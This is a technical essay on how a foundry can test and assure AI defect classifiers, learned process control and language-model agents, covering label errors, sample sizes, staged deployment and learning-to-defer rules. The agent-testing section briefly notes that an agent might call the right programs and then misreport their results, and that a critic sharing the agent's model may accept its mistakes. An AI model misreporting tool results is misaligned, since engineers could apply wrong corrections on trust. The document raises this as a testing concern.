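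The figures for castings are the least certain. According to the thesis by Voelker, who later published as Stallard, some inputs to an earlier version of the model came from an experiment with people who had never inspected a casting, some from a study of eyewitness memory, and some from the researchers' own judgement. The model helps to identify what makes inspection worse, such as poor lighting, but its percentages are not measurements.

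Peters and colleagues used eye trackers to observe inspectors at work in steel and iron foundries. On castings up to about 38 centimetres long, inspectors did not look at 59% of the surface well enough to judge it. At a foundry that made much larger castings, training in a left-to-right search pattern raised coverage from 84% to 96%. But in a laboratory experiment with 90 castings, the same kind of training reduced false alarms without significantly increasing the share of defects found, which suggests that people look directly at some defects and still accept them.

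The problem appears to persist. Daricilar (2011), in *Methodology for assessing measurement error for casting surface inspection*, found significant repeatability and reproducibility errors in the inspection of steel castings. The US Defense Logistics Agency's *Advanced Digital Characterization of Component Surfaces* (2026) still gives low repeatability and reproducibility as the reason for developing digital methods. The inspector in the example, with 10% misses and 2% false alarms, is better than any group in the table. That is plausible for a simple part with clear criteria, but a foundry should measure its own inspectors before relying on such figures.

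### When experts label the data

Developers often train and test a classifier on labels supplied by experts, whose errors limit how accurately the test can measure the classifier's performance. Suppose the foundry tests a flawless classifier on 1,000 castings labelled by its inspector. The classifier holds back the 20 defective castings, but the inspector labelled 38 as defective, of which 20 were good. The test would therefore record 20 misses out of 38, a miss rate of 53%, while a classifier that reproduced all the inspector's labels, including the mistakes, would get a perfect score.

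Most of this distortion comes from the inspector's false alarms. They cost only €100 a shift on the line, but good castings are so common that wrongly rejecting 2% of them produces as many false defects as there are real ones. Testing the software against the inspector's labels measures how well it agrees with the inspector, so the test cannot show that the software is better than the inspector.

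With enough photographs, a model in training can average out an inspector's occasional mistakes but not consistent ones. *Improving Manufacturing Applications of Machine Learning by Understanding Defect Classification* also notes that good parts greatly outnumber scrap in most factories' data, so the few examples of each defect matter a lot.

### Four ways to get better labels

A foundry can ask several inspectors to label each casting and take the majority verdict. If three inspectors had the example's error rates and erred independently, the majority would miss about 3% of defects and wrongly reject about one good casting in 1,000. The flawless classifier would then appear to miss about 6% of defects instead of 53%. But inspectors tend to find the same parts difficult. In the third round of the AIAG sample data, all three inspectors accepted the same defective part and rejected the same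 good one. Voting can also increase errors. If each inspector recognises one kind of crack only 10% of the time, a majority of three will recognise it about 3% of the time.

Adjudication sends only the disputed castings to a further expert. For the two inspectors in the kappa table, the expert would examine 42 castings instead of all 1,000. Adjudication cannot correct errors that both inspectors make. The adjudicator should also have better information than the inspectors had, since a second look alone may add little. In See's experiment, a second inspection of doubtful parts did not effectively improve accuracy. *Fast Blob and Air Line Defects Detection*, a study of a glass-tube production line, is a useful model. Expert operators examined the tubes away from the line, against a black background and under special lighting, and they checked tubes that the machine had accepted as well as those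 it had discarded.

Cutting a casting open gives the most direct evidence of internal flaws but destroys the part. An X-ray preserves the part, but someone may still have to interpret the image. Neither method shows whether a rough surface is acceptable, which depends on an agreement with the customer about reference samples. The foundry also has to choose carefully which castings to examine, because if it examined only those in the hold bin, it would find false alarms but never a miss. Müller and colleagues call this mistake conditional sampling and give the example of operators who check chocolate bars for distortion only after a machine has stopped. Random checks on released castings avoid this mistake but are expensive, since only about one in 480 is defective. It makes sense to X-ray the disputed castings first and add a random sample of released ones over many shifts.

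Field returns reveal defects that everyone at the foundry overlooked, including types that no inspector knew to look for. But they arrive late and don't reveal good castings that the inspector held back. They can also understate the inspector's miss rate. If customers reported only half of the escaped defects, the foundry would count one per shift and estimate the miss rate at about 5%, half its true value.

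## How is the software tested before it decides?

The foundry's second sub-claim is that the classifier misses no more than one defect in ten within its operating domain. The evidence comes from a series of tests, starting with stored photographs and ending on the live line. The early tests are cheap and harmless, but their conditions differ from real production. As the tests become more realistic, mistakes begin to cost money.

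### Stating the operating domain

The foundry first lists the conditions under which it expects the claim to hold. Engineers of self-driving cars call such a list an operational design domain. The casting line's list might look like this.

| Condition | Operating domain | How the foundry can check it |
|---|---|---|
| Product | One part number in one alloy | Production order |
| Camera | One model at a fixed distance and angle | Daily photograph of a reference casting |
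| Lighting | 800 to 1,200 lux at the part | Light sensor |
| Conveyor | Up to 0.3 metres per second | Reading from the PLC |
| Surface | Shot-blasted, dry, no visible oil | Spot checks by the inspector |
| Defects | Surface cracks, and surface pores wider than 1 millimetre | Reference samples that the customer has approved |

The right-hand column matters because if the domain is described only in phrases such as "normal lighting", nobody can tell whether the production line has left it. The last row excludes internal flaws, which a camera cannot see, so another inspection has to find them.

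Writing the list shows the foundry what it doesn't know, for instance whether anyone has ever photographed an oily casting. The list will still leave out conditions nobody foresaw, such as sunlight that reaches the camera only on winter afternoons.

### Checking the data

The developers then compare their photographs with the list. Even a collection of 600 defective castings might include only four cracks in the dimmest permitted light. They also need to keep training and test data apart. If photographs of the same casting end up in both sets, the classifier might recognise the casting instead of the defect. Separating the data by casting is safer, and separating it by production week is better still, since castings from the same week share moulds, metal and lighting.

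These checks can find gaps, duplicates and some of the inspectors' labelling errors, but they don't estimate how many defects the classifier will miss.

### How many defective parts a test needs

Testers next run the classifier on defective castings that the developers never used. If it catches all of them, the result supports a stronger claim when more castings were tested.

Let p be the true miss rate. The classifier catches one randomly chosen defective casting with probability 1 − p, and it catches n of them without a miss with probability (1 − p)ⁿ. To support the claim that p is below a certain limit, the foundry chooses n so that a classifier exactly at the limit would pass by luck only 5% of the time:

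(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, so n = ln(0.05) / ln(1 − p)

For a limit of 1%, this is −2.996 / −0.01005, or 298.1. The test therefore needs 299 defective castings, and the software must miss none of them. The line naturally produces that many defective castings in about 15 shifts. For small p, the number needed is close to 3/p.

The 95% confidence means that a classifier with a miss rate of 1% or more would fail the test at least 19 times out of 20. It is not the probability that this particular classifier meets the limit.

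| Claim at 95% confidence | Misses allowed | Defective castings needed | Shifts of natural output |
|---|---|---|---|
| Miss rate below 10% | 0 | 29 | 1.5 |
| Miss rate below 10% | 5 | 103 | 5 |
| Miss rate below 1% | 0 | 299 | 15 |
| Miss rate below 1% | 1 | 473 | 24 |
| Miss rate below 0.1% | 0 | 2,995 | 150 |

Testing against the foundry's own limit of 10% missed defects takes only 29 defective castings if the test allows no misses, but such a test also rejects many good classifiers. A classifier that misses 5% of defects, half the limit, has only a 23% chance of catching all 29. With 103 castings and up to five misses allowed, its chance of passing rises to 59%, while a classifier at the limit still passes less than 5% of the time. The test plan has to set the number of castings and the number of allowed misses before testing starts, because testers who keep adding castings until the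 result looks good will accept bad classifiers more often than the intended 5%.

False alarms are much easier to measure, because a single shift supplies about 980 good castings.

Finding the defective castings is harder than it looks from the table, because using 15 shifts of ordinary output means identifying all 300 or so among 15,000, including those the inspector would release. An archive of castings the inspector held back is quicker to use, but it lacks the defects the inspector missed, so the test set should also include defective castings that customers returned.

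### What the formula assumes

The 299 castings count as 299 trials only if they are independent, so that a miss on one doesn't make a miss on another more likely. Defects often occur in groups, because a damaged mould can put the same crack into ten castings in a row. If the classifier catches either all ten or none, 299 castings amount to about 30 independent trials, which support a limit of 10% rather than 1%.

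The formula also assumes that the test castings resemble future ones. Since the foundry's requirement applies to each type of defect separately, rare types need a longer test. If only one defect in 50 is of a certain type, the line needs about 73 shifts to produce 29 examples. Testing under different conditions also requires more castings. Three levels of lighting, three conveyor speeds and three surface conditions make 27 combinations, so testing 29 defective castings in each would require 783. The foundry will have to test some combinations with fewer castings and say so in its assurance case.

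A test set also loses value each time developers use it. If they try ten versions of the classifier, each with a true miss rate of 1%, on 299 castings and keep any version that passes, there is about a 40% chance that at least one will pass by luck, assuming the results are independent. The final test should therefore use castings that were not used to choose the version.

### When the limit is one failure in a million hours

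Some software has to meet far stricter limits. Suppose that learned software elsewhere in the plant stops a robot when a person enters its cell, and that it may fail dangerously less than once in a million hours. If failures occur at a constant rate λ per hour, the chance of none in T hours is e^(−λT). Setting this to 5% gives

T = ln(20) / λ ≈ 3 / λ

or about 3 million failure-free hours, which is 342 years. Ten identical robots would shorten the test to 34 years, provided that they all work in representative conditions and that someone notices every failure.

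*The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software* (Butler and Finelli, 1993) made this argument about aircraft software, which has even stricter limits. Butler and Finelli, who worked at NASA, also argued that using two separately written programs would not avoid the long test. Two programs that each fail once in 1,000 hours would rarely fail in the same hour if their failures were independent. But separate teams tend to make mistakes on the same difficult inputs, and proving that their programs fail independently would take about as long as the original test.

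Littlewood and Strigini reached a similar conclusion with a different argument in *Validation of Ultrahigh Dependability for Software-Based Systems* (1993). They considered an observer who knows nothing about a program except that it has run for t hours without failure. Under one common way of representing this ignorance, the probability that the program will run for another s hours without failure is t / (t + s). A program that has run for a year without failure therefore has only a 50% chance of running for a second year without one.

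Assessors usually know something about the failure rate before the test, and Bayesian statistics lets them use it. They assign a probability to each possible failure rate, then update those probabilities with the test result. At the casting line, an assessor who considers all miss rates equally likely at the start needs 298 defective castings instead of 299 for the 1% limit. If trials of the same classifier on a sister line justify counting 200 defective castings as already tested without a miss, 98 new ones are enough. Someone then has to defend the figure of 200, since the sister line may have different moulds and lighting.

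The method helps less with very rare failures. Suppose an assessor is 90% sure that the robot's software fails only once in a million hours, and sees a 10% chance of a hidden fault that causes a failure every 1,000 hours. After 3,000 hours (about four months) of testing without a failure, the assessor should be about 99.4% sure that this fault is absent. But if the suspected fault causes a failure only every 100,000 hours, the same test raises confidence from 90% to 90.2%. Confidence about rare failures therefore depends almost entirely on the evidence available before the test.

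For conventional software, that evidence can include a simple design, a mathematical proof or a long record of similar products. Littlewood and Strigini doubted that even this evidence could justify the most extreme figures. A neural network is harder to inspect because its behaviour depends on millions of learned numbers. Engineers therefore have good reason to leave a function with such a limit to conventional safety equipment.

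### Simulation and digital twins

A thousand copies of a simulator running side by side would get through 342 years in about four months, but they would only provide evidence about the simulated plant. The real plant may fail in ways that the simulator leaves out. The same applies to a digital twin, a computer model of a particular machine or process that engineers keep updated with data from the original.

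*Engineering Reliable Autonomous Systems* (Farrell, Luckcuck and colleagues, 2026) describes a robot arm that has to grasp space debris. Its engineers wrote 20 requirements, such as choosing a contact point and avoiding collisions, and tested them in simulation and on a physical rig. The rig exposed hardware limits that put some seemingly satisfactory results in doubt. In another case, a robot hands table legs to a person. Researchers combined simulation with formal verification, which proves properties of a mathematical model, to compare the results of different methods.

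Simulation is most useful for conditions that are too rare or dangerous to create on purpose. For example, developers looking for hazards around the sorting robot could move a simulated arm close to a simulated hand. For the casting line, they can add artificial cracks to photographs of good castings, then dim or blur the images. Before relying on the results, they should imitate some real cracks and compare how often the classifier catches the imitations and the originals. If it caught 95% of the imitations but only 80% of the originals, the simulation could not be used to estimate the miss rate, but it could still help find the light level at which performance begins to fall.

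### Shadow operation

In shadow operation, the classifier classifies live castings and the line records the results without acting on them, while the inspector continues to decide. This reveals problems that stored photographs cannot, such as a dirty lens, vibration from a nearby press or a result that arrives after the casting has passed the gate. The trial should last long enough to include night shifts, restarts after a weekend and, if possible, more than one season. The inspector should not see the classifier's results, because automation bias would make the two records agree too often.

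The foundry can then use the record to find the castings on which the inspector and the classifier disagree, and examine them closely. Over 15 shifts, about 300 defective castings reach the inspector, who misses about 30 at a miss rate of 10%. If the classifier flags 20 of those, the foundry will find them among the disagreements. The other ten remain among more than 14,000 castings that both released, and a random check of 1,400 of these would find about one. The foundry can learn more by mixing known defective castings into the flow, as it does in blind trials of the inspector.

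Shadow operation suits an inspection point because releasing one casting does not change the next. It works much less well for software that controls a continuous process. If the software would have opened a valve and the operator left it shut, the temperature a minute later reflects the operator's choice. Engineers can judge whether each proposed action seemed sensible, but to see where a series of them would lead, they have to use a simulator or let the software control the real process.

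### Releasing authority in stages

Yokogawa (2022), a Japanese maker of plant control systems, distinguishes three uses of AI that form a natural sequence: the software can propose target values to an operator, enter them into a conventional controller, or set the valves directly.

Many companies have gone no further than having the software recommend actions to operators. At Evonik's chemical plants in Marl and Antwerp, models that draw on more than a million simulations recommend operating conditions within seconds, and operators review them before making changes. According to Chemical Processing's *Evonik Applies AI Models to Live C4 Plant Operations*, daily steam use in one distillation process fell by an average of 6% after Evonik introduced a dashboard showing the recommendations in late 2024, though a before-and-after comparison cannot rule out other causes. Evonik is still developing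 a way to send the results to its control systems automatically.

Arkema, a French chemical company with 155 sites, also leaves the final decision to people for now, according to one of its directors in Alliancy's *Arkema, Lesaffre et Technip Energies misent sur la donnée* (2026). Emerson (2026) promises the same for five new AI agents for power and water plants. Both companies are describing their own policies or products, and neither gives an error rate.

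The foundry can order its stages by the cost of a mistake. A wrong hold costs a hundredth of a wrong release, so the classifier could begin by holding castings without the inspector's approval, while the inspector still approves every release. Next, it could release 100 castings a shift. These would contain about two defects, so even if it missed every one, the average loss would be €1,000. But those misses, added to the inspector's, would exceed the limit of two escapes, so the foundry should keep these castings in its warehouse until a second inspection confirms the classifier's decisions.

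Before each stage, the foundry should write down which results would allow the classifier to advance and which would send it back. A plant that produces a liquid continuously has fewer ways to limit its exposure, as a Japanese chemical plant found.

### A distillation column under learned control

The plant belonged to JSR, whose synthetic rubber business later became ENEOS Materials. One of its distillation columns separates two substances with similar boiling points. The controller has to keep the liquid at the right level and the product within specification while using as much waste heat as possible. Sudden changes in air temperature from rain or snow can disrupt the process. Yokogawa reports that conventional automatic control could not handle these conditions, so experienced operators set the valves by hand.

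Yokogawa and the Nara Institute of Science and Technology developed a reinforcement-learning algorithm called FKDPP. In reinforcement learning, software tries actions, receives a numerical reward for their results, and learns which actions earn the most. Takamitsu Matsubara, a professor at Nara, calls the design of the reward the key to the method. A reward based only on energy savings, for example, could teach the software to sacrifice product quality.

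The project took 18 months and roughly followed the order described above. Engineers built a simulator from the plant's design data, and the software learned to control the column in it. They then checked the software against past operating data, including periods when the plant had problems. Next, the software received live data while veteran operators judged its instructions. It controlled the real column only after these tests, with the plant's interlocks (devices that block dangerous actions) still in place and a plan ready in case the AI malfunctioned.

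The operators' approval was useful evidence that the software behaved sensibly, but it took a live trial to show how the column would respond to it over several days. The software ran the column for 35 days, from 17 January to 21 February 2022. The companies reported that the products met their specification and that people had to do little except watch.

Two later deployments followed. The table contains the companies' own claims, which no independent evaluation supports so far.

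| | JSR trial, 2022 | ENEOS Materials, 2023 | Fadhili gas plant, 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Controlled process | One distillation column | The same column | Removal of acid gases, by several coordinated agents |
| Basis of the claims | 35 days | Almost a year, then formal adoption | Initial results, with a detailed evaluation still under way |
| Reported benefit | Product within specification, basically no human intervention | 40% less steam and CO₂ than manual control | 10–15% less amine (the absorbing chemical) and steam, about 5% less power |

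If the 840 hours contained no failure, the test formula gives 95% confidence that the failure rate is below one in 280 hours, or about 12 days. A full year without failure would put it below one in four months. These rates are respectable for a process that operators watch and interlocks protect, but far from what a safety function needs. The longer trial is also better evidence because it covered temperature swings of about 40°C, while the first took place entirely in winter. Yokogawa (2023) reports no problems during the longer trial but does not define what would have counted as a problem.

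According to a footnote, the 40% saving covers only the steam that the plant previously used to maintain the liquid level, so the saving for the whole plant must be smaller. The announcement also says that the same control model still worked after engineers modified the plant during a maintenance stop. This is encouraging, but one success is weak evidence that the model will keep working after the next modification.

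At Aramco's Fadhili gas plant in Saudi Arabia, Yokogawa (2025) again trained the software in a simulator, then introduced it in three phases, one section of the unit at a time. Engineer Live's *Autonomous control has reached a new milestone at Aramco’s Fadhili gas plant* reports that the simulated tests covered a wide range of disturbances, the agents' stability and their behaviour near operating limits. The phased rollout limits the damage from a bad agent, but each phase can also create new interactions.

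Yokogawa claims that its software can handle situations it has not met before "to a certain extent". That limit is too vague to test, so a buyer should ask what range of feed compositions, flows and temperatures the tests covered. This question is becoming more common, as *「AI制御」に対応し「AI推定」機能を搭載した「CENTUM R7.02」を開発・発売* (2026) announces AI functions as a standard part of the company's main control system, on sale from 19 November 2026.

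### Language models that advise a machinist

A different kind of software helps correct errors in computer-controlled (CNC) machining. *Physics-Grounded Multi-Agent Architecture for Traceable, Risk-Aware Human-AI Decision Support in Manufacturing* (Hoang, Matthiessen and colleagues, 2026) describes four agents, which are programs that use a language model to choose their next step. A central agent interprets an engineer's request. An analysis agent calls conventional programs for every calculation, and a third agent retrieves facts from a database that the researchers compiled from four papers on machining titanium. A fourth, the critic, checks the result and can accept it, request a revision or refer the case to a person. An engineer must approve any change to the machine.

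The team made 16 titanium rotor blades and compared scans of them with the design at 30 points. The software splits each deviation into parts that suggest different remedies, such as error in the machine's path, gradual change from blade to blade, and a remainder that includes bending. It can then propose a correction to the tool's path or position.

To test the agents, the researchers wrote 75 questions. A third required one call to a conventional program, a third required two calls in the right order, and the rest required three or more. They counted an answer as correct if its calls matched those in scripts written by experts. They tested six openly available language models, both in the four-agent arrangement and alone with the same tools.

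On questions that needed one call, the strongest models scored perfectly with or without the four-agent arrangement. The arrangement helped far more with longer sequences, raising scores by up to 87.5 percentage points on two-call questions and by at least 32 on longer ones. With 25 questions worth four points each, no two scores can differ by 87.5 points, so that figure must come from a different count or from an average over several runs.

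The researchers also injected faults by removing some of the hints about which programs to call, then ran each question with and without the critic. On a scale from 0 to 1 that combines missing and unnecessary calls, the average score rose from 0.29 without the critic to 0.67 with it. The critic restored all the necessary calls in 61% of the 423 cases with missing hints. This is a good design because it measures the safeguard separately from the rest of the system. But a missing hint is only one kind of fault, and the score would not change if an agent called the right programs and then misreported their results.

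In one example from the paper, a user asks for corrections for blades 4 to 16, and the software returns a table with values for all 15 pairs of measuring points on the blade. The sentence above the table calls them "inspection pairs 4–16", which confuses blades with places on a blade. The values may well be right, but an engineer who believed the sentence could apply them wrongly.

Retrieval from the database helped less. It raised average accuracy on multiple-choice questions about machining from 47% to 57%, even though the questions came from the same papers as the database.

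Finally, the team checked a series of corrections in a digital twin. The predicted deviation fell from around 0.01 inches (0.25 millimetres) to within about 0.001 inches over most of the blade. The researchers present this as a check before deployment and did not confirm the result on the machine. Their simulations matched the scans on where the blade deviates most, but they did not aim to match the exact amount at each point. Such a twin can suggest which correction to try first, but showing that the result is accurate to a thousandth of an inch requires cutting and measuring more blades.

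### How agents change the test problem

The casting classifier takes only photographs from a fixed camera and returns a score, whereas a language-model agent accepts any sentence an engineer might type. Testers can set numerical limits for lighting and conveyor speed, but they have no obvious way to define the range of permitted requests or to draw a random sample of the requests people will make next year. Test questions written by researchers are likely to be clearer than those of a machinist at the end of a night shift. A sensible substitute for a random sample is to test the agent on real requests collected during shadow operation.

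Small samples also leave more uncertainty about the error rate. A perfect score on 75 independent questions would support an error rate below about 4%, while a perfect score on 25 would support one below about 11%. Language models can also give different answers to the same question, so testers need to repeat each one. Four runs of 75 questions produce 300 answers, but these don't count as 300 independent results because each question is used four times.

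Errors also accumulate over a sequence of steps. If an agent gets each step right 95% of the time and never detects its mistakes, it completes ten steps correctly only about 60% of the time. A critic can stop errors from accumulating, as it did in the machining tests. But if it runs on the same language model as the agents it checks, it may accept the mistakes they tend to make. Butler and Finelli's warning about separately written programs applies even more strongly when the programs share a model. Testers should therefore record how often the critic accepts a wrong answer as well as how much it improves the average.

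*Robotic Foundation Models for Industrial Control* (Kube, Hadwiger and Meisen, 2026) assessed 324 general-purpose models, which can learn many tasks on many kinds of robot, against 149 criteria for industrial use, including safety, response time and the cost of integration. Even the best models met only a fraction of the criteria, and each tended to be strong in only a few areas. A language model helped make the 48,276 judgements under cautious rules, and the researchers checked them against experts, so the overall pattern is more reliable than any one model's score. A model that can do many tasks still needs a separate test for each task a factory gives it.

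A plant can reduce the problem by restricting what an agent may do. In the machining example, the critic has to reject any correction above a maximum size. Engineers could put that limit into ordinary code and test it in minutes with corrections just below, at and just above it. The test would support a firm claim about the largest change the agent can make, whatever someone types. It would not detect a wrong correction within the limit, so someone still has to measure the blade.

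## How should the system choose between the expert and the software?

The third sub-claim in the foundry's case is that the choice between the inspector and the classifier is sound. Tests give an average error rate for each, but the system has to choose between them for every casting, and a casting that is easy for one may be hard for the other. The choice can follow a fixed plan, or it can be based on the classifier's uncertainty or on a comparison of how likely each is to be right.

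### A fixed division by task

The simplest plan gives whole categories of work to one decider. The classifier might judge the established part number, and the inspector everything new or oily. Suppose a share p of the castings in a category is defective, and a decider misses a share m of the defects and raises false alarms on a share f of the good castings. The expected cost per casting is then

500pm + 5(1 − p)f + the cost of the decider's time.

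When 2% of castings are defective, the inspector costs about €3.10 per casting, which includes €2 for the review and the expected cost of missing 10% of defects and raising false alarms on 2% of good castings. A classifier with the same error rates costs €1.10 because its reviews are free. The classifier could miss 30% of the defects and still cost no more than the inspector, so the foundry also has to apply its 10% limit.

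*Human in the AI loop via xAI and Active Learning* includes a table of human and machine strengths that could guide such a plan. It lists speed, endurance and consistent decisions for machines, and intuition, interpretation and handling different kinds of data at once for people. Because the table is based on earlier publications and the researchers' own observations, it is not enough to justify a particular division of work.

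A fixed division is easy to test because the expert and the software can each be tested on the same mix of castings that the plan assigns them. But it ignores differences within a category. If the classifier has high confidence on 800 castings and low confidence on 200, it still has to decide on all 1,000.

### Chow's reject rule

In papers from 1957 and 1970, C. Chow studied character-recognition programs that could reject a doubtful character instead of reading it. Rejecting more characters reduces errors but leaves more characters unread, so the program needs a threshold for rejection. *Consistent Estimators for Learning to Defer to an Expert* (Mozannar and Sontag, 2020) describes the basic rule. If the loss is 1 for an error and a constant c for a rejection, the program should answer only when its confidence is at least 1 − c. For example, if the loss for a rejection is a tenth of the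 loss for an error, the program needs at least 90% confidence to answer.

The casting line needs two thresholds, because its two kinds of error have different costs. Let p now be the probability that a particular casting is defective, given its photograph.

| Action | Expected cost in euros |
|---|---|
| Release | 500p |
| Hold | 5(1 − p) |
| Review by a perfect expert | 2 |

Releasing is cheapest when p is below 0.004, and holding when p is above 0.6. Cases in between should go to review. If no expert were available, the line would switch from releasing to holding at a p of about 0.0099, where both cost €4.95.

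The upper threshold is high enough that a casting can go to review even when it is more likely than not to be defective, because a perfect expert can rescue it for €2 if it is good.

### Learning to defer

The foundry's inspector is not perfect, and a review that ends in a mistake costs more than €2. The inspector releases 10% of defective castings, which adds 0.1 × 500p, and holds 2% of good ones, which adds 0.02 × 5(1 − p). The expected cost of a review is therefore

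2 + 50p + 0.1(1 − p) = 2.1 + 49.9p.

Releasing is now cheapest when p is below about 0.0047, and holding is cheapest when p is above about 0.053. The range in which review is cheapest is less than a tenth as wide as before, almost entirely because its upper limit fell. At a p of 0.3, holding a casting costs €3.50, while reviewing it costs about €17 because the inspector might release a defective part.

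Madras, Pitassi and Zemel (2017), in *Predict Responsibly*, introduced the name "learning to defer" for methods that take the expert's errors into account. They proved that a rule with a constant penalty for refusing to decide is the special case in which the expert's expected loss is the same on every input. That assumption fails in their example of a program that detects melanoma but is poor at recognising tumours without pigment. If the doctor is even worse at recognising these tumours, the program should decide even when its confidence is low.

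In general form, Mozannar and Sontag minimise the average loss of the whole system:

L = E[(1 − r(x)) × c(h(x), y) + r(x) × c_exp(e, y)]

Here x is the input, y the correct answer, h(x) the classifier's answer and e the expert's. The function r(x) is 1 if the system defers and 0 otherwise, and c and c_exp are the costs of the classifier's and the expert's answers. If every error costs the same and the expert's time is free, the best rule is to defer whenever the expert is at least as likely as the classifier to be right on that input. *Realizable H-Consistent and Bayes-Consistent Loss Functions for Learning to Defer* (2024) writes the expert's cost as α for a wrong answer plus β for each consultation. At the casting line, β is €2 and α is €500 or €5, depending on the error.

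The system has to estimate from data how likely the expert is to be right. A developer can train one model to judge castings and another to predict the inspector's mistakes, then compare their confidence. Mozannar and Sontag instead trained both functions together, so that the classifier could concentrate on inputs that the expert handles badly. With only 2,000 training images of everyday objects, their system reached 70.1% accuracy, compared with 62.3% for separate training. That result is relevant to a foundry with few photographs of defects. However, a classifier trained this way may be weak on the castings it normally passes to the inspector, which is a problem when the inspector is absent.

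The deferral rule may also need more than the classifier's score. In one of Madras and colleagues' experiments, a simulated expert had access to extra information but was unreliable for one group of people, because the researchers reversed 30% of the expert's verdicts on that group. A rule based on two score thresholds could not adapt to this, since a score of 0.5 might belong to either group. A rule that also used the input deferred more often where the expert was reliable. The system would need the same kind of rule for an inspector who finds cracks easily but often overlooks pores.

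### A shift under the rule

Suppose the classifier's probabilities are accurate and sort an average shift into three groups.

| Group | Castings | Defective | Average p | Cheapest action | Expected cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clearly good | 785 | 1 | 0.0013 | Release | €500 |
| Doubtful | 200 | 8 | 0.04 | Review | €819 |
| Probably defective | 15 | 11 | 0.73 | Hold | €20 |

The total is about €1,340, compared with €3,100 if the inspector reviews everything. On average, 1.8 defects escape (1 from the first group and 0.8 from the second), which is just within the foundry's limit of 2.

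Most of the saving comes from the classifier. If it decided alone, it would hold all 200 doubtful castings, and the shift would cost €1,480. By this calculation, the inspector's reviews therefore save only about €140. They may be worth more in practice, because holding 192 good castings could delay deliveries, and €5 per casting may not cover the cost of a delay.

### When the expert is busy or tired

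So far the rule assumes that the inspector can review every casting it sends them. *Learning to Assign Prediction Tasks to Agents with Capacity Constraints* (Wu, Kher and Smyth, 2026) shows that when each decider may take only a fixed share of the tasks, the best rule subtracts a constant from each decider's expected accuracy and gives the task to the decider with the highest result. The constant, called a "shadow price", rises until the decider's workload fits its share.

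At the casting line, the shadow price adds to the €2 cost of a review. A shadow price of €1 would narrow the band worth reviewing to castings with p between about 0.007 and 0.035. If the shadow price exceeded €2.36, no review would be worthwhile. As it rises towards that level, the last castings still worth reviewing are those with p near 0.01, for which releasing and holding cost about the same and the inspector's opinion is worth most. A foundry that is short of inspectors should therefore not simply send them the castings with the highest scores.

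The workload also varies within a shift. *To Defer or Not to Defer?* (Saketos, Réveillard and colleagues, 2026) studies language models that can answer questions themselves or pass them to experts, where the questions wait in a queue. Each waiting question carries a penalty, so the best rule defers less as the queue grows and may keep a question that it would have sent to an expert if the queue were empty.

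Their system also had to learn how reliable the language model was, but it received the correct answer only for questions it deferred. If a few lucky results made a certain kind of answer look reliable, the system would stop deferring such answers and no longer receive the corrections that would reveal the mistake. Saketos and colleagues avoided this by using a cautious lower estimate of the model's accuracy, so the system deferred more questions until it had enough evidence. The foundry faces the same problem with castings that the classifier releases without human inspection, so it still needs to check some of them at random.

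An expert's accuracy also changes during the day. *Learning to Defer under Expert Drift* (Mou, Wynn and Nalisnick, 2026) cites a study of 197 radiologists reading mammograms, in which the share of healthy cases they correctly cleared fell from 82.7% in the early morning to 71.7% in the late morning. The paper's method feeds the expert's latest verified results into the deferral rule, so that the rule sends fewer cases to an expert whose accuracy has dropped. If the foundry's inspector missed 20% of defects instead of 10% at the end of a shift, the band for review would shrink to values of p between about 0.005 and 0.028. To notice the change in time, the foundry would need verified results within the hour, for example from blind trials.

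*Fatigue-Aware Learning to Defer via Constrained Optimisation* (Zhang, Rosewarne and colleagues, 2026) instead predicts tiredness from the number of cases the expert has already handled. In this model, the expert's performance rises briefly during a warm-up, then falls. The rule can therefore reserve the expert's period of best performance for difficult cases, while keeping the expert's share of the work between a lower and an upper limit. *Online Learning-to-Defer with Varying Experts* (2026) adds experts who are not always available.

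Training these methods requires many expert verdicts, which cost money. *Budgeted Multiple-Expert Deferral* (2025) reports that developers can substantially reduce the number of verdicts without losing much performance. An expert who learns of a problem at the last moment can do little about it, so timing also matters. *A Conceptual Framework for AI-based Decision Systems in Critical Infrastructures* (Leyli-abadi, Bessa and colleagues, 2025) describes an assistant for power-grid operators that warns them in advance when its confidence in an action is low.

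### Why the probability must be calibrated

These thresholds are valid only if the classifier is calibrated, meaning that among many castings with a score of 0.004, four in 1,000 are defective, and likewise for every other score. If a casting has a score of 0.004 but its true p is 0.01, the line releases it at an expected cost of €5.00, although a review would cost only €2.60.

A classifier can rank castings very well and still be badly calibrated. Halving all its scores would leave the order unchanged, but many castings that need a review would fall below the threshold for release. Training data often cause such distortions. Because defects are rare, developers often train on equal numbers of good and defective parts. On a line with 2% defects, a classifier calibrated for that mixture gives a score of 0.5 to a casting that has only a 2% chance of being defective.

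The usual remedy is to compare scores with verified outcomes on new castings and learn a correction, such as a smooth curve that maps each score to an observed frequency. *Human in the AI loop via xAI and Active Learning* describes this step as essential in visual inspection because different models distribute their scores differently, so a threshold chosen for one model may be wrong for the model that replaces it.

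Checking the correction takes a lot of data at low scores, where the costly decisions are. Among 1,000 castings with scores near 0.004, about four should be defective if the scores are right, and about ten if the true p is 0.01. Chance can obscure that difference, and someone has to examine all 1,000 castings carefully. The correction also depends on the overall share of defects. If a furnace problem doubled that share from 2% to 4%, a casting with a score of 0.004 would have a true p of about 0.008.

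Saketos and colleagues measured how much poor calibration can worsen decisions. Their language models answered each question 20 times, and the share of matching answers served as the confidence score. On medical exam questions, answers with a perfect score were right only 79% of the time for one model and 68% for another, and lower scores were almost uninformative. A rule that treated each score as the probability of a correct answer had 20 to 65 times the regret of the best learning rule, where regret is the extra loss compared with a rule that knows the true accuracies. On mathematics questions, where the scores were more informative, the same rule generally worked quite well.

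### Conformal prediction, uncertainty wrappers and unfamiliar inputs

Three further methods help to decide when the classifier should not act alone. They offer different guarantees.

| Method | What it guarantees | Main assumption |
|---|---|---|
| Conformal prediction | The correct label is among those the method keeps, at a chosen average rate | Future castings come from the same mix as the reference castings |
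| Uncertainty wrapper | The error rate under stated conditions is below a limit, with a chosen confidence | The test castings for each set of conditions are representative |
| Detection of unfamiliar inputs | Only a chosen share of familiar photographs raises a false alert | Future familiar photographs resemble the reference photographs |

Conformal prediction turns a score into a set of plausible labels, and it works even if the score is not calibrated. Suppose the foundry takes 99 defective castings that the developers never used and sorts these reference castings by score. The method removes the label "defective" from a new casting only if its score is below the tenth-lowest of the 99. A future defective casting is equally likely to fall into any of the 100 positions before, between and after the reference castings. Ten of these positions are below the threshold, so on average the method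 wrongly removes the label from 10% of defective castings. For n reference castings and a permitted error rate α, the threshold is the kth-lowest score, where k is α(n + 1) rounded down.

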